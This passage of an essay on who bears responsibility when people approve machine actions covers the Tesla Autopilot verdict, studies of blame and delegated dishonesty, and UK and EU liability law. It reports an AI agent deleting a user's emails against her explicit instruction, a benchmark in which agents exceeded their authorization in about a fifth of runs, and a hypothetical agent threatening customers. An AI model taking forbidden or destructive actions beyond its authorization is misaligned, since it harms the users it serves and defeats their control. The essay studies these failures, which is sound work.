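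Tesla recorded McGee's misuse of Autopilot but did little to restrict it. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching it on again. The owner's manual warned that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and similar roads, yet the car let him use it on a country road. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but gave no audible warning of them.

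The judge, Beth Bloom, let the main claims go to a jury. She wrote that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, especially since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025). In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025).

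The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame, but the company's bill was larger than the plaintiffs' entire compensation. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla's share of that was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million to punish the company. McGee was not a defendant in the case.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed. The victims' side maintains that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla was still urging the appeal court to blame McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M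 Fatal Crash Verdict*).

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups defend Tesla against plaintiffs who said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The groups argue that none of this was customary in 2019, that braking for more hazards would mean more false alarms and rear-end collisions, and that makers who fear such verdicts will leave out features that save lives.

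The point about false alarms is serious, but the argument is much weaker when applied to blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The car already lowered its maximum cruising speed when it wasn't on a highway, so it could evidently distinguish highways from other roads, at least roughly, and Tesla's manual already specified which roads were suitable. The brief also describes McGee's misuse as extraordinary, which is hard to reconcile with the 23 lockouts Tesla had on record.

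It probably mattered that the victims were a couple standing beside the road, because a driver can accept a risk only for himself. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the plaintiffs included the driver, who had been drinking. The jury in that trial found that Tesla was not to blame.

### Blame, control and dishonesty in experiments

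The Florida jury's percentages are in line with an experiment by Awad and colleagues, published in 2020. They asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, either of which could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine sharing control both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation. That supports Elish's worry, though people reading a short description have much less information than jurors who see the maker's records.

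People may also feel less responsible as a machine takes over. In an experiment by Berberian and colleagues (2012), participants supervised a simulated aircraft with different amounts of automation and estimated the delay between their action and its result. People tend to perceive this delay as shorter when they feel they caused the result. With more automation, participants perceived longer delays and reported feeling less in control. Feeling less in control doesn't reduce anyone's actual responsibility, but it might make an approver less inclined to check.

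People can even delegate to avoid responsibility. Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so that lying earned more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they only had to set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, no more than 16% were honest. Vaguer instructions seem to make it easier for people to get a dishonest result without feeling that they asked for it.

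Approving a plan instead of each step can let users get misconduct they want without openly approving it. A manager who tells an agent to "get the invoices paid faster" may be hoping it will threaten customers, though she would never approve the threats one by one. If the agent then makes them, she is more responsible than the wording of her instruction suggests. Köbis and colleagues didn't test approval of individual reports, but a prompt that read "Report a six, although the die showed a two?" would make it hard for users to pretend they didn't know the report was false.

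### How the law moves responsibility

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a point at which responsibility moves from the driver to a company. Before the government authorises a car as self-driving, it must be satisfied that the car can drive safely and legally without anyone watching, and a company must accept responsibility for how the car drives.

| Situation | Who answers for the way the car drives |
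|---|---|
| The driver uses an assistance system | The driver |
| An authorised self-driving feature is on | The company |
| The car asks the user to take over | The company, until the time allowed runs out |
| That time has run out | The user |
| The car needs no user in the driver's seat | The company and a licensed operator |

Under the Act, a person who switches on the self-driving feature gives up most of the responsibility for what the car does, although people usually assume that approving an action makes someone responsible for it. She must still see to matters such as insurance and seat belts. The weakest part of the arrangement is the handover, when she has to take back control. Someone who has legally spent an hour without watching the road may need a while to understand what is happening, so whether the rule is fair depends on how much time the car allows. The Act also creates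 offences for marketing that could mislead people into thinking an ordinary car can drive itself, which is directly relevant to the name "Autopilot". The government has aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to go on learning when they decide whether it was defective, so a maker can't avoid liability simply because its machine changed after the sale. This closes part of Matthias's gap. However, the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data but not lost business, so it wouldn't cover the cost of the missed meeting.

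If a defective product and a third person's mistake together cause a harm, the maker is still fully liable to the victim. If the Florida crash had happened under these rules and a court had found the car defective, Angulo and the Benavides family could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla, which could then have tried to recover a share from McGee. They would probably not have received $200 million in punitive damages. The maker may owe less if the victim was partly at fault, so a user who approves a harmful action may weaken her own claim without affecting a bystander's.

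### When a machine exceeds its approval

So far the person has either approved an action or failed to stop it, but Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, explicitly withheld her approval. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to take no action until she said so, but it began deleting messages anyway. In her post on X, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she says that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

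The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) explains that her real inbox was much larger, and that her instruction was apparently lost when the software compressed the material to fit the model's working memory. When she later asked the agent about the rule, it replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This reply is poor evidence of what happened, because her question had just reminded the agent of the rule.

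Yue can't be responsible for approving the deletions, but she gave the agent the ability to make them and relied on one sentence telling it to wait. She called this a rookie mistake. The agent's developers made a more basic mistake if that instruction could disappear from its memory and a user couldn't stop the agent from her phone. A human assistant who exceeded her authority would be personally accountable, but software can't be sued or fired, so the user bears the loss unless the maker has to pay for it. The new EU directive might not help in a case like this, because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

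Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how often agents exceed their instructions, described in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases and developed them into 286 tasks, each specifying what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions would go beyond the request. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but has no permission to post there from the user's account. The researchers deliberately left the forbidden action possible in the test environment, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to do so.

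The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents went beyond their authority in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Raising the reasoning effort made almost no difference to the rate overall, and combinations that finished more tasks did not stay within their authority more often.

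In 87 pairs of matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the environment contained a planted attack (17.6%). Makers may have trained their models much more to resist attacks than to leave alone things that nobody mentioned.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They built the tasks from known failures and added pressures that might lead an agent to overstep, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But they counted only the forbidden actions listed for each task, and the agents may have overstepped in other ways. The tasks were also limited to five minutes, so there was less chance of an instruction getting lost than in Yue's inbox.

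Agents could contact a simulated user at any time. When they did so before finishing, they overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. The difference remained after allowing for the model, framework, effort and type of task. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may be more likely to ask when the limits of their authority are easy to see. The simulated user also always answered at once, never got tired and refused every forbidden action the agent proposed, so a real user would probably stop fewer of them. Asking about one action also doesn't stop an agent from taking another that it never mentions.

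### What an approval has to include

Approving a machine's action makes a person responsible for the outcome to the extent that she could have used the approval to make a better decision. To do so, she needs information about what the machine will do, time to consider it, enough competence to judge it, and real power to refuse.

| Person | Information | Time | Competence | Power to refuse or stop |
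|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | Wrong | A minute at most | Trained to trust the system | Yes, at apparent risk to their lives |
| Uber's operator | The road ahead | Several seconds, if watching | Yes | Yes |
| Tesla's driver | The road ahead, but too much faith in the car | About 11 seconds, if watching | Yes | Yes |
| OpenClaw's user | No proposal to judge | None | Yes | Not from her phone |

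The operator and the driver had most of what they needed, so it was fair to hold them partly responsible. The Patriot crew had the formal power to decide but almost nothing to base a decision on. Neither verdict clears the companies or the army, because one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. The same point came up in the debate over alcohol interlocks.

When one of the four conditions is missing, responsibility should go to whoever could have supplied it. If a prompt hides what a script will do, the designer is responsible. If a clinic gives a physician 20 seconds for each prescription, the clinic is responsible, even though she signed the form. Responsibility is harder to assign when the missing condition is competence, because a person can be at fault for agreeing to approve things she doesn't understand. But an employer who knowingly appoints such a person is more at fault.

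A user has a real power to refuse only if she can use it without undue difficulty or penalty. An employee who has to justify every refusal but no approvals will soon learn to approve. Her refusal must also prevent the outcome. If the agent can reach the same result another way, or continues after being told to stop, she never controlled what happened.

Anyone who later relies on a user's approval should have to show more than a recorded click. A useful record would include what the prompt displayed, how long it stayed open, how many other prompts the user had answered that day, and whether the machine then did only what the user had approved.
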